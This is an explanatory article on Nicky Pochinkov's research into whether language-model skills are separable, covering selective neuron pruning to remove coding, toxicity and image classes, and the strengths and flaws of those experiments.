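# Nicky Pochinkov's work on separating and pruning capabilities in language models

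## The question of whether a language model's skills sit in separate parts

Nicky Pochinkov is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He studies the internal organisation of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same model can write both computer code and short stories, and Pochinkov asks whether these skills sit in different parts of it. If they do, someone might be able to remove the part for code without harming the model's ability to write stories. His question is about modularity, the degree to which a network consists of distinct parts that do distinct jobs.

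Pochinkov began this work in the summer of 2022 at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where John Wentworth supervised him. Since then he has mostly worked on his own, and the Long Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, has paid for part of his work. He led a project at the 2024 AI Safety Camp, which brings people together in small research teams, on predicting what a language model will write far beyond its next word. According to the team's write-up, *Modelling Trajectories Interim Results*, the work continued with a group of mentees from SPAR, another mentoring programme. He was also a teaching assistant at ARENA, a London course in machine-learning skills for AI safety, and was in charge of its computing infrastructure, in September 2025 and again in January and February 2026.

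### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Nobody designs a coding section or a storytelling section, so if the model has such sections, they formed during training because they helped with prediction.

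Pochinkov began with OPT, a family of models from Meta that have the standard design, the transformer. He sets out its layout in *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, his first study of the subject, from 2022. The smallest OPT model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, it starts like this for an input x:

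output = x + attention₀(x) + feedforward₀(x + attention₀(x)) + …

An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It contains several heads, 12 in the smallest OPT model, which work in parallel. A feed-forward layer handles each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 middle units is a feed-forward neuron, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. Pochinkov also counts attention neurons, by which he means the individual numbers in a head's output just before the layer writes that output to the residual stream.

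Pruning a neuron means deleting it, for example by fixing its output at zero. Engineers usually prune to make a model smaller and cheaper, so they look for neurons whose removal will barely affect its performance. Pochinkov instead wants to prune neurons to damage one skill while leaving the others intact.

Pochinkov's method is a form of machine unlearning, a term with two senses. The older sense is removing the influence of particular data points from a trained model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their records. Ideally, the model then behaves as if those records had never been in the training data. The other sense is removing a skill, and this is how Pochinkov and Schoots use the term in *Dissecting Large Language Models*, a 2023 workshop paper. Removing a skill has no obvious ideal result to compare with, because a model learns a skill like coding from an enormous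 number of texts, many of which also taught it other things. The practical test is whether the model still has the skill and which other abilities it has lost.

### Why separate parts would be useful

Pochinkov credits Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher who had written about modularity in neural networks, with inspiring the project. Part of the background is that living things have many distinct parts with different functions, which suggests that modularity is useful enough to recur. One hypothesis was that neural networks would also become more modular as they grew.

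Pochinkov hopes that people could one day replace an AI system's goal with a better one. This would work if some part of the system held the goal and did nothing else, but it is far from certain that such a part exists. Separating coding from prose would not show that a goal has a particular location. In 2023 Pochinkov wrote that he wanted to learn to tell "tasks" from "goals" in language models and had made no direct progress on it. Coding is a task, while a goal would be whatever steers the output over a long stretch, and it may only become visible in behaviour over time. In *Modelling Trajectories of Language Models*, his proposal for AI Safety Camp, he calls understanding models' goals one of the most important problems and says that too few people work on it.

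The same proposal includes a more modest use for unlearning, which is to test findings from interpretability research (the attempt to work out what happens inside a model). If a researcher has correctly identified the circuit that performs task A, deleting that circuit should ruin task A and nothing else. Passing this test is much harder than giving a plausible explanation of what the circuit does.

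Pochinkov prefers pruning to task arithmetic, an existing technique that makes a model less toxic by training a copy on toxic comments, working out how its weights changed, and subtracting that change from the original. He objects that doing the equivalent with a very powerful system would mean deliberately training it to be evil, which for some systems could be catastrophic in itself. Pruning only requires running the existing model on examples of the unwanted behaviour. In a quick comparison, he deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons and 1% of the attention neurons from an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). This gave roughly the same trade-off between lower toxicity and lost performance as task arithmetic had given on a model with 774 million parameters. The difference in size makes this a loose comparison, and the average toxicity of the pruned model's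 comments rose again when he kept pruning.

### The 2022 search

In his 2022 study, which involved no pruning, Pochinkov first considered two existing ways of finding modules and gave up on both. One treats a network as a graph and checks whether its connections fall into clusters. This suits simple networks, but the size of a transformer's graph would depend on the number of input tokens. The other looks for a bottleneck, where one module passes a condensed summary to the next. This doesn't suit transformers either, because the residual stream carries the input through all the layers, so the information never has to be condensed. When he examined layers individually, the feed-forward layers did show a bottleneck, but the attention layers had no clear one.

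So he compared activations on four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. He cut each text to 512 tokens, ran it through OPT models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and recorded the vectors at each layer for ten positions near the end. Then he computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the model used different parts for different kinds of text, vectors from the same kind of text should be similar.

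Texts of the same kind did resemble one another to some extent. In the outputs of the attention layers, all the texts looked alike at first. The resemblance faded through the middle layers, and towards the end the machine-learning papers grew similar to one another, as did the samples of Linux code. In the last layer all the texts became more alike again. The larger model followed much the same pattern over its 32 blocks. But the Vox articles hardly resembled one another, which would make it difficult to identify a part of the model for journalism. They shared a publication but little subject matter, so the similarity between texts may have reflected topic more than style. Pochinkov, who had hoped to find style, drew much the same conclusion. The sample was very small, at ten texts, and he reported no strong evidence for or against modularity.

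Pochinkov soon came to doubt the measure itself. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector that is almost zero counts as much as a huge one. Two near-zero vectors ought to count as similar, since in both cases the layer contributes almost nothing, but they can get any score. In the comments under the post, Pochinkov wrote that cosine similarity "probably won't be too useful" for much deeper analysis, though it had shown some trends. He tried a version that kept the relative lengths and got essentially the same results. A reader suggested checking more directly which attention heads and feed-forward layers become active for which topics, as a brain scan does for sights and sounds. Pochinkov answered that he had been thinking of the same analogy and that his method had not followed it as well as he would have liked. He had checked individual attention heads only in the smaller model, and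 had not found that they sorted the texts any better.

Two texts can also produce different activations in the same neurons, which leaves no separate neurons to remove. A better similarity score would not fix this. The 2022 post had already suggested a better test: remove everything from a model except what it needs for code, give it a passage of Shakespeare, and see whether it continues in code. Pochinkov also noticed a flaw in this test. Someone could alter the last step, where the model turns its vector back into tokens, so that the network outputs code while still processing Shakespeare internally.

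### Measuring separability

In March 2023 Pochinkov published a long technical post in which he started removing parts of models. He studied separability, a narrower notion than modularity, which he defines as how far different parts of a system are separately responsible for different tasks. He used OPT and Galactica, a Meta model trained on scientific text. He measured general ability by how well the models predicted tokens in the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text, and compared this with how well they predicted code. In a harder comparison, he tried to separate Python from code in general.

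Pochinkov runs the model on both kinds of text, scores each neuron by how much more it matters for one than for the other, deletes the highest-scoring neurons and measures the damage. He has to repeat these steps because other parts of the model often compensate for the deleted ones. He measured accuracy on samples of 100,000 tokens. Some versions of the measure counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the model's ten most likely, and some skipped the 50 most common tokens, which are easy to guess and reveal little about skill.

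Each round of pruning is followed by measurements of the model's accuracy on code and on general text. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a path from the intact model to one that performs badly on both, which Pochinkov calls a pruning trajectory. Random pruning should hurt both skills about equally, so its path is close to a straight diagonal. Pruning that successfully targets code should destroy that skill first, making the path bulge away from the diagonal.

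An invented example shows how he turns the bulge into a percentage. Let the intact model have a score of 1 on both skills, and let (code, general) performance pass through (1, 1), (0.5, 0.95), (0.1, 0.8) and finally (0, 0). Put code on the horizontal axis and join the points with straight lines. The area under the path then comes in three strips:

- from 0 to 0.1 on the code axis, the average height is 0.4 and the area 0.04;
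- from 0.1 to 0.5, the average height is 0.875 and the area 0.35;
- from 0.5 to 1, the average height is 0.975 and the area 0.4875.

The total is 0.8775, which is doubled to 1.755 so that the straight diagonal has an area of exactly 1. Separability is 100 × |1 − doubled area|, or 75.5% here. Random pruning scores near 0%. A perfect cut, which removed all the coding ability before affecting anything else, would score 100%. If the aim is to keep code and destroy the rest, the doubled area falls below 1 instead of rising above it, and the absolute value puts both cases on one scale.

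These are the figures he gives in his summary:

| Skills to separate | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code from general text | about 45–65% | about 65–75% |
| Python from other code | about 0–20% | about 20–35% |

The effect in the first row is real and clearly larger than that of random pruning, but the summary figures are a little flattering because they are closer to Pochinkov's best results than to his average. In the body of the post, he typically reports areas of 0.3 to 0.7 for keeping only code and 1.4 to 1.7 for keeping only general text, which correspond to 30–70% and 40–70%. Keeping only code was harder, and the pruning seemed to reach a limit even in larger models. Pochinkov suspected that this was because code is full of comments, which need ordinary English.

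Python was harder to isolate, which is unsurprising because it has much in common with other programming languages. In the smallest models, pruning aimed at Python was almost indistinguishable from random pruning. Model size made a large difference to isolating Python but only a small one to separating code from general text, so the results gave limited support to the idea that bigger networks are more modular. Pochinkov had not thoroughly tested the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, but guessed that it would be slightly more modular.

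He also found that cutting feed-forward neurons separated the skills better than cutting attention neurons. He inferred from this that feed-forward layers are more task-specific and attention layers more general, but warned that his fuller explanation was "particularly likely to be incorrect".

Other researchers, using different methods, have since also found that skills are only partly separated. A 2025 study, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used network analysis and found distinct clusters with their own patterns of skills, though these were far less tightly localised than skills in some biological brains. The question is still far from settled. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues described the way models organise functions into modules as "highly unexplored".

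Pochinkov lists many flaws in his own measurements. The Pile contains some code, so removing coding ability also lowers the "general" score, and the true separability may be higher than the figures suggest. But the figures may also overstate separability, because a small drop in next-token prediction can hide a large loss of the abilities people actually want. He thought it would make more sense to look only at models that are still close to their original performance. At the third point in the invented example, the model has lost a fifth of its general performance, which might already make it useless. Without that point, the score falls from 75.5% to 45%.

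The study also has two smaller problems. Pochinkov assumed that random pruning gives an area of 1 and did not rescale the scores to the area it gave in practice. He also switched datasets partway through without recomputing the list of common tokens to skip, although he believed that the results still held qualitatively. The most important flaw for the original question is that the percentage depends on both the model and the pruning method. A low score may mean that the skills overlap, or only that he deleted the wrong neurons.

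## How selective pruning removes a skill, and how well it worked

Selective pruning is a method of choosing which neurons to delete from a model to remove a skill. Pochinkov developed it with Nandi Schoots, a researcher at King's College London. They presented it at a workshop in 2023 and gave the full account in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024). They tried to remove coding ability, toxic comments and the recognition of certain kinds of image. The models they pruned came out between 2019 and 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

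### The procedure

Selective pruning needs two datasets. The forget dataset contains examples of the unwanted skill, and the retain dataset contains examples of what should survive. In the main experiment, the forget dataset was code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The retain dataset was the Pile, minus the text that its labels identify as coming from GitHub. The steps are much the same as in Pochinkov's earlier study:

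1. Run the model on both datasets and record each neuron's activations over about 100,000 next-token predictions.
2. Work out how important each neuron is to each dataset.
3. Score each neuron by dividing its importance to the forget dataset by its importance to the retain dataset.
4. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.
5. Go back to step 1 with the pruned model.

Deleting a feed-forward neuron means setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, along with its bias (a constant added to its input). Pochinkov and Schoots did not change the parts of the model that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Changing those parts might only stop the model from using certain words, which it may also need for other kinds of text. Leaving them unchanged also rules out the trick with the last step that Pochinkov had worried about in 2022.

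In the code experiments, they repeated the loop 50 times, until no feed-forward neurons remained, and measured the damage after every step. In practice, a user would stop much earlier, for instance once general accuracy had fallen by a set amount.

The method takes little computing power because it needs no further training. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers. They cite estimates that several other unlearning methods cost 2% to 9% as much as retraining the model, which is a lot of money for a large language model.

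Pochinkov and Schoots tested how much rescoring the neurons after each cut matters by comparing the loop with a one-step version on OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The one-step version scores the neurons once, in the intact model, and deletes as many as desired from the top of the list. It did slightly better at first, though the difference was close to the measurement noise. Its results became erratic as more neurons were deleted, and code accuracy sometimes rose when they removed more of the neurons that supposedly supported code. They preferred the loop overall, but someone who wants to remove only a few per cent of the neurons may not need it.

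### Scoring a neuron

Pochinkov and Schoots start from the observation that most neurons output zero, or something close to it, most of the time. They treat zero as a neuron's way of passing on no information. A neuron that often moves far from zero on code is then probably doing something for code. They tried four measures of importance. For a neuron with activation z(d) on input d, and a dataset D of N inputs, these are:

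- **Frequency:** the share of inputs for which z(d) is above zero.
- **Mean absolute activation:** (1/N) Σ |z(d)|.
- **Root mean square:** √[(1/N) Σ z(d)²].
- **Standard deviation:** √[(1/N) Σ (z(d) − z̄)²], where z̄ is the neuron's average activation on D.

The measures can rank the same neurons very differently. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.5 on every input, while another outputs 10 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest. The first has the higher mean absolute activation, at 0.5 against 0.1, but its standard deviation is zero, while the second's is about 1. Frequency isn't useful for attention neurons, because their negative values aren't set to zero and a positive value has no special meaning.

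Pochinkov and Schoots used mean absolute activation for most of their results because it was the most reliable measure for choosing which neurons to prune. The choice of measure made little difference for feed-forward neurons in OPT but a large difference for those in Galactica. When they reversed the task and tried to remove general ability while keeping coding ability, mean absolute activation was no longer the best measure for feed-forward neurons, and some measures for choosing attention neurons did worse than random selection. They suspected that better measures exist.

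The score combines the two importances:

score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε)

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. (Readers who look up the paper should know that its pseudocode swaps the two datasets' labels. Followed literally, it would delete the neurons that matter most to the skills worth keeping.)

An invented example shows how the score behaves. Take three neurons, with code as the skill to remove and mean absolute activation as the measure:

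| Neuron | Importance on code | Importance on general text | Score if ε is negligible | Score if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 17.6 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 10 |

The method is meant to remove neurons like A, which is very active on code and almost silent otherwise. B is active on both and should stay. C is barely active on anything, but if ε is negligible it has the highest score and is pruned first, because a ratio ignores absolute size. A larger ε corrects this by lowering the scores of faint neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots give no value for ε, but the example on the PyPI download page for *taker*, Pochinkov's pruning software, uses 0.001 for feed-forward neurons and 0.0001 for attention neurons. The first value puts A well ahead of C, but with the second, C would still score slightly higher, at 18.2 against 18.0.

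Deleting C does little harm beyond wasting a place in the 2%. Deleting a very active neuron can do more. A neuron with an importance of 90 on code and 60 on general text would score only 1.5, but it would still be deleted before B, and both skills would lose a large signal. Increasing ε would not prevent this. The score also leaves out a neuron's outgoing weights, which determine how strongly its activation affects the rest of the model.

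### Removing code

The largest OPT model in the experiments had 6.7 billion parameters. When pruning had reduced its accuracy on general text by 5%, its accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. By the time accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. These percentages are relative to the model's accuracy before pruning. For comparison, the smaller OPT-1.3B predicts about 70% of code tokens and 51% of general tokens correctly before pruning. The same relative falls would leave it at about 46% on code and 49% on general text after the lighter pruning, and at about 14% and 41% after the heavier pruning.

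So the lighter pruning makes the model much worse at code without removing the skill, while the heavier pruning removes most of the skill but seriously damages other abilities. Still, the pruning was clearly selective, since performance on the forget skill fell further than on the retain skill in every model and pair of skills they plotted. Python was again harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. In image models, recognising birds was quite easy to separate from recognising other things.

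Pochinkov and Schoots also measured perplexity, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each correct token, not just on whether its first guess was right. Perplexity is e raised to the negative average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

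In the same OPT model, pruning raised perplexity 64-fold on code and 2-fold on general text. If the intact model had a perplexity of 4 on code and 10 on general text, these would rise to 256 and 20. The difference is large, but doubling the perplexity on general text is still a substantial loss in performance. By comparison, in their toxicity experiment, described below, Pochinkov and Schoots stopped pruning GPT-2 when its perplexity had risen by about 3%.

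These figures measure only next-token prediction, so the model may lose the ability to write a working program well before its accuracy nears zero. Low accuracy also does not prove that the skill is permanently gone. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, researchers who had tried many unlearning methods found that a little further training usually restored the skill almost immediately.

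More recent work has shown that some skills can be removed by disabling smaller parts of a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), disabling just five of more than a thousand attention heads made a model's performance in mathematics collapse, but it could still answer general-knowledge questions and write fluently. This looks much more selective than the 80%-for-20% result, although mathematics may be easier to isolate than code.

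### Removing toxic comments

Pochinkov's earlier comparison with task arithmetic used models of different sizes. For the new comparison, he and Schoots used GPT-2 Large, the same model that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues edited in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They took their data from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. They put comments rated 0.8 or higher in the forget dataset and those rated 0.2 or lower in the retain dataset.

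They then had the model continue the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and used an automatic classifier to rate how toxic the results were. To check for wider damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Task arithmetic had raised perplexity by 0.5, so they pruned attention neurons 0.5% at a time until it had risen by the same amount, which required removing 6.5% of them. They also pruned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, removing 0.5% each of its feed-forward and attention neurons in a single step.

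| Model | Toxic outputs | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, as measured by Ilharco and colleagues | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| The same after task arithmetic | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, as measured by Pochinkov and Schoots | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| The same after pruning | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5% | 0.06 | 7.90 |
| The same after pruning | 0.0% | 0.03 | 7.94 |

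Pruning clearly made GPT-2 less toxic, at a small cost in perplexity, but it is much less clear that it beat task arithmetic. Out of 1,000 outputs, 0.3% is three toxic comments and 0.8% is eight, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Pochinkov and Schoots also took the task-arithmetic figures from the earlier paper rather than running the method themselves. The two teams got different results even for the unedited model, so their measurements must have differed somehow. One possible reason is that the earlier paper does not specify how much Wikipedia text to use, and Pochinkov and Schoots chose 100,000 tokens. Overall, the two methods seem to have done about equally well.

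Pochinkov prefers pruning because it doesn't require training a deliberately toxic copy of the model, which these figures don't reflect. The copy that Ilharco and colleagues trained produced toxic text 57% of the time.

The Llama result is based on even smaller numbers. The original prompt produced toxic text less than 1% of the time, so Pochinkov and Schoots switched to another one, which produced 15 toxic outputs in 1,000 before pruning and none afterwards. Zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. They checked for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and the score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But guessing would score 25%, so the model was less than 9 points above chance before pruning, which left limited room for the exam to show a loss.

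A low count of toxic outputs is also weak evidence of success by itself, because a broken model rarely writes anything recognisably toxic. Ilharco and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting toxic text. This reduced toxic outputs to 0.0%, but perplexity rose above ten billion.

### The collapse of Llama 2

Something similar happened to Llama-2-7B after Pochinkov and Schoots pruned it a second time by the same amount, removing about 1% of its feed-forward neurons and 1% of its attention neurons in total. Its MMLU score fell to 0% and its perplexity rose above 100,000. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The share of outputs above the toxicity threshold stayed at zero, but the average toxicity rating rose because the text was garbled.

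The collapse did not occur when they pruned only attention neurons, so they attributed it to pruning the feed-forward neurons. They suspected that the method had deleted a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its vectors between layers. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the weakness in the scoring rule, which can select a neuron with very large activations for deletion as readily as one with small activations.

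Later research makes the idea more plausible. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), setting a few individual weights to zero raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model, 4,400-fold. Deleting a neuron zeroes all the weights attached to it, so deleting the wrong neuron could remove one of these "super weights". The original evidence for them came mainly from OLMo and the Llama family. Not every model seems to have them among its largest weights, since removing the largest weights from Google's Gemma-2-9B did no harm. These results don't prove what went wrong in Llama 2, but they show that the share of a model that someone deletes is a poor guide to the damage.

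General accuracy fell so abruptly that there was almost no warning of when to stop pruning. The model looked nearly unchanged after the first step but was useless after the second. Anyone pruning feed-forward neurons in such a model would need to prune in very small steps, test the model after each one, and keep a copy of the previous version.

### Removing a class of images

Pochinkov and Schoots also compared selective pruning with other unlearning methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They tried to make a vision transformer, a transformer for images, forget rockets or mushrooms. A model retrained from scratch without the unwanted class provides a natural standard of success for this task, which is missing for coding.

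Besides accuracy, they reported the success of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a picture was in its training data. A high figure for the forgotten pictures means that traces of them remain. These are the results for rockets:

| Method | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% |
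| Retraining from scratch | 90.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Selective pruning | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The four other methods in the comparison kept between 84.0% and 87.6% accuracy on the remaining classes, so selective pruning preserved more of that accuracy than any method except retraining. When the class to be removed was mushrooms, selective pruning again kept the most accuracy on the other classes, at 89.5%, but the model still recognised 3.0% of the mushrooms.

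The closest competing method was selective synaptic dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023), a few months before the workshop paper. It also compares importance to the forget data with importance to the rest, but it works on individual weights and measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each one. The method changes a weight only if it is, say, ten times as important to the forget data as to the training data overall, and it usually shrinks the weight instead of deleting it. With the standard settings, a weight 18 times as important to the forget data keeps one eighteenth of its size.

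Foster and colleagues considered deleting every weight above the threshold, which would have been closer to selective pruning. They objected that this treats a weight that is barely above the threshold the same as one that matters almost only for the forget data. The same objection applies to Pochinkov and Schoots's 2% rule.

Foster and colleagues also argue that an unlearned model should match the retrained one, even if it still classifies some of the forgotten examples correctly. In one test, their vision transformer retrained without rockets still put 22% of rocket pictures in the correct broad category, because it had learned about other vehicles. Getting every rocket wrong would be a sign that someone had tampered with the model. By this standard, selective pruning came very close to retraining on rockets, where the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 3.2% for retraining.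 It was further off on mushrooms, at 2.8% compared with 0.7%.

The ranking of the methods is fragile, though. Pochinkov and Schoots took the retraining figures from Foster and colleagues but ran the other methods themselves, and for some of those their results differ widely from the earlier paper's. A method called UNSIR left 0% accuracy on rockets in Pochinkov and Schoots's test and 65% in the earlier one. Ordinary further training on the remaining classes left 60% in their test and less than 1% in the earlier one. Differences that large must come from how each team set up the methods, and they are far larger than the half a percentage point by which selective pruning beat dampening on the other classes. The comparison supports the claim that selective pruning can compete with established methods on this task, but not that it is the best of them.

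### The need for a suitable dataset

Suitable data was readily available for all of these experiments. GitHub holds a lot of code, the comments came with toxicity ratings, and the pictures had labels. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method can only remove a skill that a dataset captures neatly, and that people will often want to remove skills for which no such dataset exists.

They hoped the method would extend to dangerous skills such as manipulation. This would be difficult because a manipulative message and an honest attempt to persuade can use much the same words, and someone would have to tell them apart reliably before pruning could start. The score also responds to any difference between the two datasets, intended or not. If most of the manipulative examples were sales emails, the highest-scoring neurons might be those that help the model write sales emails.

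## Whether the skill is gone, and what pruning shows about a model's structure

Even with an ideal dataset, a fall in accuracy shows only that pruning disrupted a skill. The deleted neurons may have held the whole skill, or they may have been one part of a mechanism that the model could repair. Pochinkov has made claims about how models organize their skills and whether pruning removes them permanently, but he has tested the former far more than the latter.

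### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned either feed-forward or attention neurons in four models and compared how selectively this removed coding ability. After each pruning step, they measured the drop in accuracy on code, apparently relative to the intact model, and subtracted the drop on the Pile. The table gives the largest difference over 50 steps. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa is a Meta model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

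| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Dropout in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 10% |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | none |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 10% |

Feed-forward pruning was clearly more selective in three of the models, which supports Pochinkov's earlier view that feed-forward layers are more specialised. In Pythia there was no difference in selectivity.

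Pythia is also the only one of the four trained without dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected it to spread each skill over many redundant neurons, which would make skills harder to separate. Their results suggested the opposite, so they proposed that dropout makes neurons more specialised. They cite Edoardo Pona's finding that dropout suppresses superposition, the packing of several unrelated features into the same neurons. With less superposition, deleting a neuron disrupts fewer unrelated features.

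This is a reasonable guess, but one model without dropout is very little evidence for it. The families differ in other ways too. OPT sets negative activations to zero, while the other three use a smoother function. Galactica has no biases, and EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile itself, which is the retain dataset here. Dropout also can't explain the whole pattern, because OPT and Galactica had the same amount of it, yet feed-forward pruning had an advantage of 31 points in OPT and 11 in Galactica. A proper test would train two copies of one model that differed only in dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots suggested adding dropout to attention neurons but left that to future work.

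### Whether neurons are the right unit

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried deleting whole attention heads, scoring each head by the average or median importance of its neurons. This worked much worse. On a more lenient accuracy measure and after 20 steps, the largest gap was 15 to 19 points for heads, 35 to 38 for attention neurons and 39 to 66 for feed-forward neurons. (OPT and Galactica have identical figures for both heads and feed-forward neurons, which may be a copying error.)

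Pruning units smaller than an attention head raises a difficulty because the head's "neurons" might be an arbitrary way of dividing up its work. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W_v, averages the results over tokens, and multiplies by a second matrix W_o to write to the residual stream. Nothing in between acts on the individual numbers, so one could insert any invertible matrix M, replacing W_v with MW_v and W_o with W_oM⁻¹. The head would then compute the same thing with different neurons.

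Pochinkov tried to find a better division with singular value decomposition, which factors the product W_oW_v into USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns and S is diagonal. He replaced W_v with √S·Vᵀ and W_o with U√S, which barely changed the model's accuracy, as expected. Pruning along the new directions brought no benefit and may have been slightly worse. This surprised him, and in his 2023 post he took it as a sign that the model's computations might already align with single neurons.

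I think the result is weaker than that, and so is the argument he gave for it.

If neurons were the natural unit, pruning along other directions should have been clearly less effective. It was about equally effective, which is at least as consistent with neither neurons nor the other directions being special. Another explanation, which Pochinkov offered, is that singular value decomposition may be the wrong tool, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise can rotate their directions.

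He supported this by arguing that random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so it would be easier for training to keep computations aligned with the neurons. He calculated that over 87% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within 0.001 of zero, and over 99.995% within 0.005. These figures are wrong because he used (1 − |x|)^(n−2) for the density of the cosine similarity x in n dimensions, which drops much too steeply. The correct density is proportional to (1 − x²)^((n−3)/2), with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.022 here. Only about 4% of pairs fall within 0.001 of zero, and about 18% within 0.005.

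Random directions are still usually close to perpendicular, with about 98% of pairs having a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero. But this isn't evidence that neurons are natural units, because rotating the axes leaves the angles between vectors unchanged. Such evidence could come from something that treats each neuron separately, such as the step in a feed-forward layer that zeroes negative values. Attention neurons have no such step, so the case for them as natural units remains weak.

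### A map of skills in Mistral 7B

Two follow-up papers from 2024 extended the work to newer models. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied a vision transformer and Mistral 7B, an open language model. For each of 19 kinds of text, they pruned feed-forward neurons until Mistral's next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%. They then measured the effect on the other kinds of text and on the subjects of the MMLU exam. The set of neurons tied to one kind of text made up 3.4% of the total on average.

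Much of the damage was on text and subjects related to what was removed. After they pruned coding ability, accuracy fell to 80% of its original level on text from GitHub and 86% on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers. It stayed at 93% or above on all the other kinds of text, although a few exam subjects lost more, such as formal logic, which fell to 80%. Pruning ability on PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, cut the exam score in professional medicine to 65%. Exam questions look little like research papers, so this is useful evidence that the pruning affected knowledge and not only the style of a kind of text.

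There were also some strange results:

- Removing philosophy papers cut accuracy on proceedings of the European Parliament to 44%, far below the 78% that came from targeting the proceedings themselves. The proceedings are in many languages, so the pruning may have hit neurons for foreign-language text.
- Removing legal texts left the professional law score unchanged. But that score stayed at exactly 100% of its original level after most of the other removals too, so the exam may have been a poor detector.
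- Removing code raised the abstract algebra score to 118%. The percentages in that row fit a starting score of 28 correct answers out of 100, so the gain was probably five questions on an exam where guessing gets 25.

In the vision transformer, pruning for one class of images also harmed related classes, such as insects and other invertebrates. The pruning became much less selective when the target was an 80% loss instead of 50%. The researchers suspected that the attention layers, which they had not pruned, were still passing on too much information.

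Pochinkov and colleagues then repeated the neuron selection on an untrained copy of each model, with random weights. The overlaps between neurons chosen for different kinds of data resembled those in the trained model. Training still changed the overlaps substantially, generally reducing extreme ones between dissimilar categories and keeping or increasing those between similar ones. The team read this as some evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains useful subnetworks that training refines.

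An overlap in a trained model does not prove a shared skill, because similar inputs produce similar activations even in a network that has learned nothing. A method that picks neurons by their activations will find overlaps between similar datasets in either case. The comparison also used only one random copy of each model.

As a separate check, the researchers grouped the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, into 96 groups per layer in the vision model and 128 in Mistral. If a layer had real modules, the neurons for one kind of data should fall into a few groups. They did so more in the trained models than in the random ones, especially in the early layers of the vision model and in the early and late layers of Mistral. The match was far from complete, but it is better evidence of learned structure than the overlaps alone.

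### What value to give a removed neuron

Selective pruning fixes a removed neuron at zero, on the assumption that zero carries no information. But some attention neurons usually stay around a nonzero value. Setting one of these to zero removes its information but also gives later layers an unusual input, which could itself do harm.

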